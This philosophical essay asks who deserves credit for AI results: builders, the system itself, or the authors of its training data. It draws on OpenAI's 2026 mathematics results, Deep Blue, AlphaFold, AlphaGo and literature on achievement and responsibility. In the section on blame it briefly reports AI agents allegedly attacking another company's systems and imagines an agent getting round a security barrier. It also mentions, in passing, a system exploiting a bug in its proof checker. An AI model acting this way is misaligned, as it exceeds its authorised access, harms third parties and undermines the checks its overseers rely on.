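Premise 2 looks true of the lemma. The engineers can't have intended anyone to prove a statement that didn't exist when they trained the model. They couldn't have described the proof in advance, and they don't decide what users ask. They could have prevented the proof by never releasing the model, but that gives them only as much control over it as a landlord has over a novel written in a room he could have refused to rent.

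When a company gives its own model a problem, it is less clear that the builders didn't intend or foresee the result. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten long-standing problems, all from an unreleased model. The staff who ran the model presumably hoped it would solve them. But in running it they were users as well as builders, and they still didn't know what the arguments would be.

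### General and particular intentions

Defenders of the builders can reply that premise 2 considers only particular intentions. The engineers intended to make a model that was good at proving theorems, even though they didn't intend this particular proof. Someone who develops a measles vaccine never learns which children it saved, but we still give them credit for saving those children, because they were trying to save children from measles and succeeded through skill.

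On this reply, therefore, builders deserve credit for a result only if it is of a kind they were aiming at and comes about because of their skill.

This seems to be enough for the vaccine, but a proof is different in one way. Each life the vaccine saves is valuable for the same reason, and the developer had that reason in mind all along. People often admire a proof for the particular idea that makes it work, and the builders did not have that idea in mind. Their general intention covers the fact that the model proved another theorem, but not the idea it used.

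Builders' claim to credit also depends on how general their intention was. When OpenAI's early instruction-following model also worked in languages other than English, the company could have claimed credit because it wanted the model to be useful, and following instructions in French is useful. But by that reasoning, someone who only wanted good things to happen could claim credit for almost any good result. Builders have a better claim to results in mathematics, because they now train models on mathematical problems and check the answers.

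### Teachers, breeders, parents and prospectors

A teacher wants her pupils to become good at mathematics, and 20 years later one of them proves a famous theorem. She deserves credit for teaching him well, but the theorem is his. This suggests that someone who sets out to make others good at something, and does it skillfully, deserves credit for their ability but not for everything they do with it.

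Unlike a language model, the pupil is a person who can take the credit himself. But even if a language model can't deserve credit, its share doesn't automatically go to the builders. Sometimes nobody deserves credit, as with a beautiful sunset. If the builders deserve credit for the idea in a proof, it has to be because of something they did.

Someone who breeds sweeter tomatoes gets credit for the new variety, even though she selected for sweetness without designing the genes. Every cross involves luck, but she makes a sweet variety likely by tasting the fruit and keeping the best plants. Developers who try many training methods and keep those that do best on tests also make good results likely, so they can claim credit for them too. If a gardener wins a prize for a tomato of this variety, the breeder can take credit for its sweetness, but probably not for any size that came from the gardener's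 watering.

Intending a general kind of result isn't enough to earn credit for it without skill. Suppose a couple hope for a musical child, and their daughter inherits an unusually good ear. They intended this kind of result and caused it, but doing so took no skill. They may still deserve credit for finding her a teacher and supporting her practice.

Prospectors intend to find gold without knowing where it is. Whether their finds show skill depends on how often they would have succeeded by luck. Suppose a prospector digs 100 holes and finds gold in five. If random digging in the same valley would strike gold in one hole out of 20, luck alone would produce about 100 × 1/20 = 5 finds, and the prospector deserves credit only for the digging. If random digging would strike gold in one hole out of 1,000, luck would produce about 0.1 finds, and the prospector evidently can tell where gold is likely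 to be.

Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI reported the ten results without saying how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. That number matters for foresight, because a company can expect success on the next problem if its model solves half the problems it tries, but not if it solves one in 500. The number matters less for judging skill, because nobody produces a correct proof of a hard theorem by stringing symbols together at random, and according to OpenAI these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Even a low success rate is therefore good evidence that the model has some mathematical ability and that its builders knew what they were doing.

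### Deep Blue and the Fredkin Prize

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a $100,000 prize for the creator of the first computer to beat the world chess champion under standard tournament conditions (Peterson, 1997). According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, Feng-hsiung Hsu set out to win the prize after he began designing chess chips as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. IBM hired him and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989. In May 1997 their machine, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½.

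No member of the team could have beaten Kasparov. Yet Hsu, Campbell and their colleague A. Joseph Hoane Jr. split the prize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

The team meets the condition of intention, since the project's goal was to beat the world champion. It also had some control. After Kasparov won the first match in 1996, the team doubled the size of the system. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Campbell says that the team also built "a lot more knowledge about chess" into the hardware, so that the machine could better tell good positions from bad ones. The team falls short on foresight. It may have expected to win, but Deep Blue considered 100 to 200 million moves a second, so nobody could have worked out its next move by going through the same steps during a game.

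The Fredkin prize rewarded the Deep Blue team for making a system that could beat Kasparov. It did not reward them for playing chess, and Hsu was not made a grandmaster. The machine's victory determined when the prize would be won, but the money went to the team because they had built the machine. Descriptions of the prize can obscure this. The Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue Team receiving Fredkin prize* (1997) describes it as a prize for the first computer to defeat a world champion, and Peterson similarly writes that it honours the first program to do so.

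Hsu told reporters that "a computer is a tool". But if a tool's actions count as its user's, and the team used Deep Blue to play the match, then Hsu and his colleagues beat Kasparov at chess, which sounds wrong. They built something that beat him. That is a different achievement and arguably a rarer one, since there had been 13 world champions by then and no earlier machine had beaten any of them in a match. So one can think the builders fully deserved their prize without thinking Deep Blue was a tool in the strict sense.

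Suppose Deep Blue played a quiet move that grandmasters admired. The team deserves credit for Deep Blue's good play in general. It might also deserve some credit for this particular move if Deep Blue chose it because of a king-safety rule that Campbell had added. If the search produced the move in a way that surprised everyone, the team's claim to the move is weaker, though its claim to the victory is just as strong.

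Builders also have a stronger claim to credit for Deep Blue than for a language model. Deep Blue's team wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand and had one goal, which they could state exactly. A language model gets most of its knowledge from training, and its engineers want it to be good at many things.

### The Nobel Prize for AlphaFold

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry is closer to the present case, because half of it was for an AI system that got its abilities from training. Proteins are long strings of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and since the 1970s researchers had been trying to predict the shape from the string. In 2020 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind presented an AI model, AlphaFold2, that could do it. They shared half of the prize, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

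The official reason for their half was "for protein structure prediction", which mentions neither AlphaFold nor any particular protein. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), credits the two men with developing a model to solve a 50-year-old problem. It adds that with the model's help they have predicted the structures of virtually all the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified. So the prize was for solving a general problem. They solved it with the model, and its predictions, taken together, were the evidence that they had.

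If people deserved credit only for results they had individually intended, Hassabis and Jumper would deserve none for almost any of the 200 million protein structures. The Academy evidently thought that a general intention and the skill to carry it out were enough. More than two million people had used AlphaFold2, and in its announcement the Academy credited researchers among them with progress in understanding antibiotic resistance.

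A predicted protein structure is more like a life saved by a vaccine than like a proof. Its main merit is accuracy, and one prediction rarely contains an idea that makes it better than an equally accurate prediction for another protein. Hassabis and Jumper were aiming for accuracy, so their general intention covers nearly everything good about the result. By the same argument, the builders of a language model deserve credit for its proofs usually being correct, but not for the ingenuity of a particular proof, except to the extent that they trained the model to find ingenious proofs.

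The two prizes show that experts don't ordinarily require builders to foresee particular outputs before giving them credit. Neither proves that the winners deserved what they got, since only people could win and the judges couldn't have given money to a machine even if they had thought it deserved some.

### Whose ability does the result show?

Virtue epistemology, which understands knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities, includes an account of credit that explains why the judges might have been right. Ernest Sosa and John Greco, two of its main defenders, hold that knowing something is a kind of achievement, in which a person gets at the truth through ability. *Knowledge and credit* (Lackey 2008) illustrates the idea with basketball. When the professional Allen Iverson makes a difficult long-range shot, he deserves credit because the ball went in through his ability. If Lackey made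 the same shot, it would be luck, and she would deserve no credit.

This account helps the builders because it makes credit depend on whether the result came from their ability rather than on what they foresaw. But a language model's proof seems to come most directly from the model's ability, and Jennifer Lackey's main objection to Sosa and Greco is about success that comes from someone else's ability.

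In Lackey's example, Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The woman he asks happens to know the city extremely well and correctly tells him that it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where the tower is, but he got it right because of her ability. He only picked a sober adult and believed her. Lackey concludes that Morris has knowledge without deserving credit for it, so knowledge isn't always an achievement of the person who has it.

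Her opponents have replied in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* sets out:

- Sosa gives Morris partial credit. He compares him to a quarterback whose pass leads to a touchdown. The pass shows the quarterback's skill, but the touchdown shows the skill of the whole team.
- Greco says that people who succeed together can all deserve credit, even if one of them contributed much less than another, as long as their own efforts and abilities were "appropriately involved".
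- Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris really knows where the tower is. In Riggs (2008), *Two problems of easy credit*, he also separates two meanings of credit. A true belief can be attributable to Morris without his deserving praise for it, and Riggs thinks that knowledge requires only the first.

Lackey answers with the case of Fiona, who is driving through farmland, sees a barn and believes that it's a barn. She is right, but only by luck, because every other "barn" in the area is a painted front that farmers put up to look prosperous. Sosa, Greco and Riggs all need to say that people who are right by luck in this way don't deserve credit. But Fiona used her own good eyesight, so her abilities were much more involved in her success than Morris's were in his. Lackey thinks that under any standard loose enough for Morris to deserve credit, Fiona deserves it too.

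Morris is most like a user who asks an AI system a question and believes the answer. The builders are more like a school that trains city guides. Suppose the woman who gave him directions at the station had trained at such a school, and the tower was built after she left. Even if nobody at the school knows where the tower is, her directions show that she can find her way around Chicago, and that ability shows that the school is good at training guides.

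In the same way, a proof shows the model's ability to prove theorems, and the model shows the builders' ability to make such models. These abilities are different, as the Deep Blue team showed by building a machine that played chess better than they could. On the view that credit is for success through ability, the builders clearly deserve credit for making a model that can prove hard theorems. Whether they also deserve credit for each theorem it proves depends on whether credit for a model's success passes to the people who made it.

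Sosa's quarterback example suggests that builders deserve some of the credit. But a touchdown is a team's achievement because the players work together. In later work, Greco similarly treats the speaker and hearer in testimony as partners in a joint action. This account fits the hundreds of engineers who build a model together, each of whom could claim only a small part of it. It fits the engineers and the model less well, unless the model can be a partner.

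The encyclopedia also describes a more helpful idea from Greco, that what counts as the explanation depends partly on what is unusual and partly on what we want to know. If a tiger wanders into the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building and people panic, we say that the tiger caused the panic because its presence was unusual. People's fear of tigers was also necessary, but they were already afraid of tigers the day before.

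Someone might ask why a theorem that had been open for decades was proved in August 2026. <br>

OpenAI's model, rather than a competitor's, proved the theorem because OpenAI had built a better model, so the builders' ability is a large part of the explanation. The companies that made the chips and supplied the electricity are a smaller part, because they supply OpenAI's competitors too. But the builders' ability explains very little about why the proof uses one construction and not another. The builders therefore have a good claim to credit for the fact that the theorem now has a proof, but a poor one for how the proof works.

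### Can builders take the credit and refuse the blame?

AI systems also do harm that their builders didn't intend. If a company takes credit for an unforeseen proof because it made the system, it seems that it should also take the blame for unforeseen harm. And if it says that nobody could have predicted the harm, it seems to give up its claim to the proof. The Silicon Reckoner reader who proposed a rule tying credit to blame wonders whether AI companies would then accept liability for the bad effects of their software.

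By contrast, OpenAI's statement about the ten results declined to claim human authorship of the arguments, which it said its system had generated, but took responsibility for their correctness. One of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, which insists that authors are human, called this "very clever and extremely political". OpenAI still described the model as its own, though, so it kept the credit for having built it.

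Responsibility is easier to assign for correct proofs than for harm. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI because the company's experimental AI agents had attacked another company's systems that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges both that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines".

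The two allegations are compatible. Someone who lets a badly trained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, or whether it will bite anyone that afternoon, but they can foresee that a child might get hurt. Similarly, a company might have no idea what its agents will do next and still have good reason to expect a certain kind of harm. The distinction is the same as that between general and particular intentions. A builder who claims credit for a proof because it was the kind of thing the model was meant to produce can't then insist that blame requires foreseeing the exact harm.

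Even so, blame for negligence and praise have different conditions. The California Legislature summarised existing law as making people responsible for the results of their wilful acts and for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is to blame, though he didn't mean to hit anyone. But he deserves no praise if he misses his turning while reading the message and happens to block a bank robber's escape.

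| | Blame for negligence | Praise for a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Not necessary | Usually necessary, at least in general terms |
| Foresight | A careful person would have foreseen harm of this kind | Not necessary, if the result came from skill |
| Conduct | Too little care | Skill that made such a result more likely |

A builder that made its model skilfully and took every reasonable precaution could therefore deserve credit for an unforeseen proof and no blame for an unforeseen accident. Another builder could deserve blame for an accident but no credit for a welcome ability it never aimed at. So critics who blame a company for harm while denying it credit for its model's discoveries aren't necessarily inconsistent.

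California law allows for such differences. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But it can still offer evidence that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault.

The consistency argument works best when the success and the harm come from the same ability. Suppose a company advertises that its agents find ways round obstacles. If one of them gets round a security barrier, the company can't easily say it had no reason to expect this. It can still argue that the barrier was as strong as any careful company would have made it.

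## Can an AI system itself deserve credit?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. As with Deep Blue, the engineers deserve credit for building a machine that could win, but they have a weaker claim to its best moves. The philosopher Phillip Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that the win was AlphaGo's own achievement.

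### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the developers first trained the program on thousands of expert games and then had it play against different versions of itself. It has two neural networks, a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that predicts who will win.

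On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above one of the opponent's. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind says that Go players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about 100 moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee said he had taken AlphaGo for a mere machine until he saw this move.

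Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Estimates like this come from the policy network, which the developers trained to give each legal move the probability that an expert would play it. The figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone choosing a point at random would have played there about 30 times as often as an expert.

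The impressive part is that AlphaGo could tell that such an unlikely move was good. To choose a move, it looked ahead at many possible continuations. In simplified form, it kept exploring whichever move had the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*/(1 + *N*)

where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is how often the search has already tried it, *Q* is how good the resulting positions have looked on average, and *c* is a constant. A move with a tiny *P* gets little attention at first, and gets more only if *Q* turns out to be high. Silver said that AlphaGo "really discovered this for itself", in a remark that McFadden (2017) quotes in *The Artificial Intelligence of Google’s AlphaGo*.

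In the fourth game Lee played a brilliant move, move 78, and went on to win. Google gave it odds of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37, and nobody doubts that Lee deserves credit for it. Hassabis thinks that "true original invention" would require more than move 37, such as inventing a game as deep as Go. That standard is too high for deciding who deserves credit, because Lee hasn't invented such a game either.

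### Bradford's conditions for an achievement

Kieval relies on *Achievement*, a 2015 book by the philosopher Gwen Bradford. In her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process and the product it competently causes. The process has to be something an agent does, as von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*. The difficulty requirement excludes trivial actions, such as tying one's shoes, and the competence requirement excludes lucky successes. *Gwen Bradford, Achievement* (Hassan 2015) discusses the example of an archer who shoots badly but hits the bull's-eye because the wind blows the arrow into it.

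Bradford measures difficulty by effort rather than complexity. Talking in one's native language is complicated but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a few minutes is simple but difficult. She counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a light task that went on long enough would be more difficult than an hour of gruelling work.

She understands competence as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the result. The number needed depends on the activity. Building a robot competently, for example, takes more knowledge than tying shoes.

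Kieval argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement in Bradford's sense, and that we can attribute it directly to AlphaGo. He also points out that systems like AlphaGo often succeed through new and insightful processes that their designers can't follow.

### Is anything difficult for a machine?

In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything. Karlan suggests that playing Go is "the easiest thing in the world" for the program, since it can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds.

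One reply is that a machine's effort is the computation it does. Current language models often do much more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. But Bradford counts only intense effort, and a chip that runs for an hour works no harder at any moment than one that runs for a minute. Using more chips at once may be more intense, but nothing in the machine obviously corresponds to a runner's struggle to keep going. Effort may not always involve a struggle, though. Von Kriegstein points out that people who are completely absorbed in an activity can work extremely hard without forcing themselves.

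Another reply is that difficulty depends on whom we compare AlphaGo with. Bradford says that playing a hard piece with ease isn't an achievement for a virtuoso violinist, but is one by the standards of a broader group. Beating Lee would have been difficult for almost any human player, and earlier Go programs had only reached amateur level. But by that standard, any powerful machine would seem to achieve something. Karlan notes that a fighter jet could beat Usain Bolt over 400 metres, which would be difficult for any sprinter, but we don't think the jet has achieved anything as a sprinter.

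A better reply is that achievements don't have to be difficult. Karlan's example is SwamPerlman, a being with a virtuoso's abilities that comes into existence in a swamp three seconds before a concert and plays a Paganini concerto flawlessly. Karlan thinks this is a real achievement even though SwamPerlman has never struggled. But then AlphaGo's ease of play can't disqualify it either, so Karlan's case has to rest on competence.

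### Does competence require understanding?

Karlan also objects that only agents can cause things competently, because doing so requires beliefs or the ability to respond to reasons. On many accounts, AlphaGo has neither.

Whether an AI system has beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) argues that we should view an AI system as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to do so. It defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. By these definitions, AlphaGo's estimate of who is winning is a belief, and its ranking of winning above losing is a desire. Hauser's pocket calculator has nothing similar, since it follows its procedure without predicting the outcome.

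AlphaGo's beliefs, if it has any, are extremely narrow. They don't include the fact that Go is a game or that Lee is a person. But Bradford's condition concerns beliefs about how the agent's actions cause the result, which is what AlphaGo's estimates are about.

Von Kriegstein (2018) gives a different account of competence, on which someone reaches a goal competently only if their actions make success likely and they take those actions for that reason. AlphaGo's moves did make winning likely, and it selected them because of its estimates of the chance of winning. A critic can reply that a number caused AlphaGo to select the moves and that it had no reason for selecting them. But Lee can be described in a similar way, since his neurons caused his hand to move.

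Karlan prefers to explain competence by capacities and dispositions, as Sosa does, rather than true beliefs. AlphaGo does well by this standard because it reliably beats strong opponents. So its win may well be an achievement on a definition that requires only ability, though it probably isn't one on Bradford's definition, which requires effort. Karlan would still deny that AlphaGo is an agent.

### Would AlphaGo's achievement be worth anything?

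Kieval worries that artificial achievements might have no value. Bradford imagines two equally good novels. Smith had the usual trouble writing his, but while Jones was writing his, he suffered from depression, his house burned down, his dog died and his wife left him. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is more valuable because he overcame more. She explains this by saying that achievements exercise two central human capacities, rationality and the will. AlphaGo isn't human, so this explanation may not apply to its win.

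Achievements probably don't have to be human to be valuable, however. Karlan imagines discovering aliens who exercise their rational will just as people do, and argues that the discovery would not make our own achievements less valuable. The aliens' achievements would presumably be valuable too. Hirji (2019), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, argues that Bradford pays too much attention to the will, and that an achievement can express any of a range of capacities. This view strengthens the case for crediting AlphaGo, which seems to have no will in Bradford's sense but does something like reasoning when it compares moves.

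Sharadin (2023) is more optimistic in *Coopting Artificial Achievement*. He expects artificial achievements to create a great deal of public value, meaning value that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. In Go, for example, Silver says that top players now study and use opening patterns that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, found by playing against itself. This is a reason to be glad that AlphaGo exists, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo deserves credit, just as the mould that makes penicillin deserves no credit for the millions of lives it has saved.

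### Does being designed take credit away?

Someone could accept everything Kieval says about AlphaGo's play and still object that the system only did what people designed it to do. Philosophers have considered a similar problem about people.

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would lead to it, and creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. It develops into Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie weighs his options, decides what would be best and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

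The zygote argument then runs as follows:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie isn't morally responsible for what he does.
2. In this respect, Ernie doesn't differ significantly from someone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe is morally responsible for anything.

Mele presents this as a serious challenge to people who think responsibility is compatible with determinism, but he doesn't commit to the conclusion.

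In *The Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011), John Martin Fischer rejects the first premise. If the same zygote had come from an ordinary couple with no plans for what their son would do at 30, Ernie would have had the same thoughts and made the same decision. If he is responsible in that case, it's hard to see how the intentions of a goddess he has never heard of could change this.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias reject the second premise in *Defeating Manipulation Arguments* (2017). They argue that Ernie's action depends more reliably on Diana's intention than on his own character and reasoning, because she would have designed a different zygote to get the same result if circumstances had been different. Ordinary people's actions have no such outside source.

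Suppose Diana had wanted Ernie to prove a certain theorem. If Fischer is right, Ernie deserves credit for the proof, so being designed can't by itself prevent a machine from deserving credit.

If Deery and Nahmias are right, Ernie may lose the credit to Diana, who planned this specific proof and must have known how it would go. But the builders of a language model are more like ordinary parents, because they have never heard of most of the theorems it proves. Their ignorance weakens their own claim to credit for a proof, and it also removes one reason for denying credit to the system. AlphaGo is an intermediate case, because its developers planned for it to win but didn't plan move 37.

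One could also accept the argument's conclusion. In a deterministic universe, machines would then deserve no credit, but neither would Lee.

Anyone who would give credit to a designed human but not to a designed machine needs to find a difference between them other than design. An unused power to alter someone doesn't take away their credit: a mathematician would still deserve credit for her theorems if a surgeon could rewrite her memories but never did. So it isn't enough that a company can change its model's weights whenever it likes, while Diana leaves Ernie alone after creating him. More promising differences are that the human is conscious, cares about the result or can answer for it. Any of these might justify treating the two differently.

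### From tool to agent to moral status

Discussions of AI often run together three separate claims: that a system is more than a tool, that it is an agent, and that we owe it something. Dron's dishwasher isn't a tool by his definition, but it isn't an agent either. Someone can also call a system creative and still call it a tool. Hassabis credits AlphaGo with a creative move and still describes future general AI as potentially "the ultimate tool" for science.

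Some standards make it harder than others to show that an AI system is an agent. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses a modest standard, on which a system is more of an agent the more it adjusts its behaviour in the way that something with beliefs and goals would. Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the much stronger claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. By contrast, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that philosophers usually explain action in terms of mental states, which AI systems are not known to have.

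To deserve credit, an AI system probably has to do more than behave as if it had goals, since a thermostat nearly does that. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms. He thinks experiments could test for this commitment by checking whether the system can adjust how it pursues a goal to keep using its resources well. In mathematics, one relevant norm is that a proof should be valid. A system would show some commitment to this norm if it went back and repaired a gap that its checker had missed, but not if it exploited a bug in the checker.

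Something can be an agent even if we owe it nothing for its own sake. A company, for example, can make plans and sign contracts but has no feelings to hurt. We can also owe things to a being that isn't an agent in any demanding sense. We owe a newborn baby a great deal, though it can't form plans or answer for its conduct.

The relevant fact about the baby is that its life can go well or badly. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes a welfare subject as something that can be made better or worse off, and notes that some philosophers think a being could have moral status without consciousness, for example because it has desires that can be satisfied. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some AI systems already have wellbeing. It discusses language agents, which are language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan, and argues that their wellbeing doesn't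 depend on consciousness.

The conditions for deserving respect may differ from those for having wellbeing. Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that a cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, and that we owe such speakers respect because they respect us. He denies that we owe language models this kind of respect. His argument could be right even if a language model had wellbeing, since we owe consideration to animals that have no respect for us.

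### Does deserving credit require consciousness?

Deserving credit doesn't require being able to benefit from it. The mathematician Évariste Galois died in 1832, aged 20, years before others recognised the importance of his work. He deserves credit for that work, even though the credit can't benefit him.

Still, Galois was once a person whom others could wrong. A rival who published his papers under another name would have deceived the public and wronged him. If DeepMind had falsely credited a grandmaster with move 37, it would have deceived the public, but it's hard to see how it would have wronged AlphaGo.

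People can also deserve credit for ideas that didn't come from conscious thought. Henri Poincaré reported that one of his important mathematical ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he wasn't thinking about the problem, and we give him credit for it. Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary can fairly reply that Poincaré had consciously worked on the problem beforehand and understood the idea when it came. But on that view, someone must be conscious to deserve credit, even if the idea itself didn't come from conscious thought.

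*Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, that we can call an AI system creative if its original and valuable outputs come from an ability to produce such things repeatedly. When a person has this ability, we usually express our approval as praise. We still approve when generative AI has it, but our approval doesn't imply that the system deserves anything.

AlphaGo found move 37 through its own ability, so it is reasonable to attribute the move to AlphaGo and admire its play. Credit in the strict sense is harder to justify, because it recognises that something is owed to someone, and there is little reason to think that AlphaGo can be owed anything. Language agents are a more difficult case. If *AI Wellbeing* is right that their lives can go better or worse, it might matter whether a particular agent wants recognition for its work. But a model can learn from human writing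 to ask for recognition, so such a request would be weak evidence that the agent wants it.

### Keeping people responsible

Treating an AI system as a responsible agent might make it easier for people to avoid blame. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) holds that the people and organisations that develop and use AI must remain morally and legally responsible for it, and that blaming an artificial agent is no substitute for holding them to account.

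There is a real danger that crediting AI systems will help companies escape liability, because a company facing a lawsuit has an obvious motive to blame its machine. But liability and praise can go to different parties. An employer can be liable for a delivery driver's accident even though the driver gets the praise for good service. We could likewise credit AlphaGo with a move without excusing DeepMind from any liability.

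In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a critic of calling AI a collaborator, argues that robots are tools for extending our own abilities, and that treating them as persons encourages us to misplace both our concern and our responsibility. By "slaves" she means servants that people own and that are not themselves people. Because people decide what robots are like, including their goals, she thinks we have a duty not to build robots that we would owe anything to.

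Bryson can accept that machines could matter morally and argue that this is why we shouldn't build ones that do. Her argument therefore avoids a common complaint about the tool view, that it begs the question by assuming machines could never matter morally. But her advice is easier to follow when builders know what they are making. Developers keep finding abilities in language models that they hadn't planned, so a company might unintentionally build a system that can be wronged. Her argument would then give us a reason to blame the company, but it wouldn't show that the system was owed nothing.

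## Do the people whose work trained the system deserve a share?

A language model that proves a theorem has learned from textbooks, papers and online discussions by thousands of mathematicians. None of them proved this theorem, but some people think a model's abilities are mostly the stored work of the people who wrote its training data, who therefore deserve much of the credit.

### The cultural-technology view

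*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, argues that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries are, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. Cosma Shalizi, one of its four authors, explains in a blog post (CRS, 2025) that ideas always pass from one mind to another through something outside both, such as speech or diagrams, and that a cultural technology changes how this happens.

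The article also compares models to markets. Many buyers and sellers each know something about the supply of wheat, and the price sums up their knowledge in one number, leaving out most of the detail. A model similarly summarizes an enormous body of text in an incomplete but useful way. It can also rework the text, for example by putting a plain argument into flowery metaphors. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

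This seems right about cover letters but less convincing about the proofs of 2026. Farrell and colleagues expected models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. Nobody had proved these theorems before, so a model had no existing proof to summarise. Developers also now train models on problems with checkable answers, which can teach a model methods that were not in anyone's text. Farrell and colleagues do allow that models might find unprecedented connections between people's works, and at least one of the 2026 proofs fits that description well.

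### Lanier's proposal to credit and pay data authors

Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, has argued for years that AI is a collaboration between people, not a new kind of creature. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, Boran (2026) reports that Lanier compares a language model to Wikipedia, except that the contributions are less voluntary and the contributors less visible.

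Lanier calls his alternative "data dignity". *Data Dignity* (Lanier and Balwit, 2020) proposed paying people more often for the value they create online, where they usually trade their data for free services. *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (UCTV, 2023) summarises a 2023 talk in which Lanier suggested explaining a model's output by calculating how much particular inputs had influenced it. He also wants recognition for data authors. *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that science depends on citations and that "we don't erase each other".

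In *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, an essay for USC Annenberg, Lanier concedes that the two ways of thinking about AI are technically equivalent. He recommends the collaborative one because it makes AI less frightening and easier to use well. Those may be good reasons to adopt it, but they don't show that the people whose work trained the system deserve credit. AI is also a collaboration only in a loose sense, since someone who posted a proof online in 2012 wasn't trying to help build a language model.

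Paying people is also different from crediting them. A company could pay a mathematician for the use of her papers and still present her idea as its own. It could also cite her prominently without paying her, as other mathematicians do when they build on her work.

### Human experts learn from others too

A mathematician gets the credit for a theorem she proves, even though she spent years studying other people's proofs. So training a model on people's work doesn't by itself entitle them to the credit for its results.

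But mathematicians do owe something to the people they learn from. They don't thank their algebra teachers in every paper, but they cite a paper if their proof uses its argument. Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians cite the work they rely on directly, and normally not the earlier work on which it relied. If we apply the same custom to AI, someone whose particular argument turns up in a model's proof has a claim to a share, but someone who wrote an algebra textbook the model trained on doesn't have a claim to a share of every proof it produces.

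Bachman worries that this custom will gradually hide human work. Suppose a person proves theorem A, a model uses A to prove B, and another model uses B to prove C. The paper on C will cite only B. He thinks this loss of credit may be unavoidable, and that if we see mathematics as a product of humanity as a whole, we may have to accept it in exchange for faster progress. But citing a paper takes very little effort, so this is no reason to leave out human work that a proof uses directly.

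One could object that human learning is different because the mathematician's teachers agreed to teach her and received a salary, while most people whose work trained the system never agreed to its use. This is a serious point about consent and payment, but it has less to do with credit. Someone who learns geometry from a stolen textbook owes the bookshop the price of the book, but she still deserves credit for her theorems.

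The comparison with human experts doesn't show that the model deserves the credit either, because the model may not be the kind of thing that can be owed credit.

### What OpenAI's ten papers left out

In August 2026 some mathematicians complained that OpenAI had not followed the custom of citing earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported objections to two of the ten results the company had announced at the start of the month.

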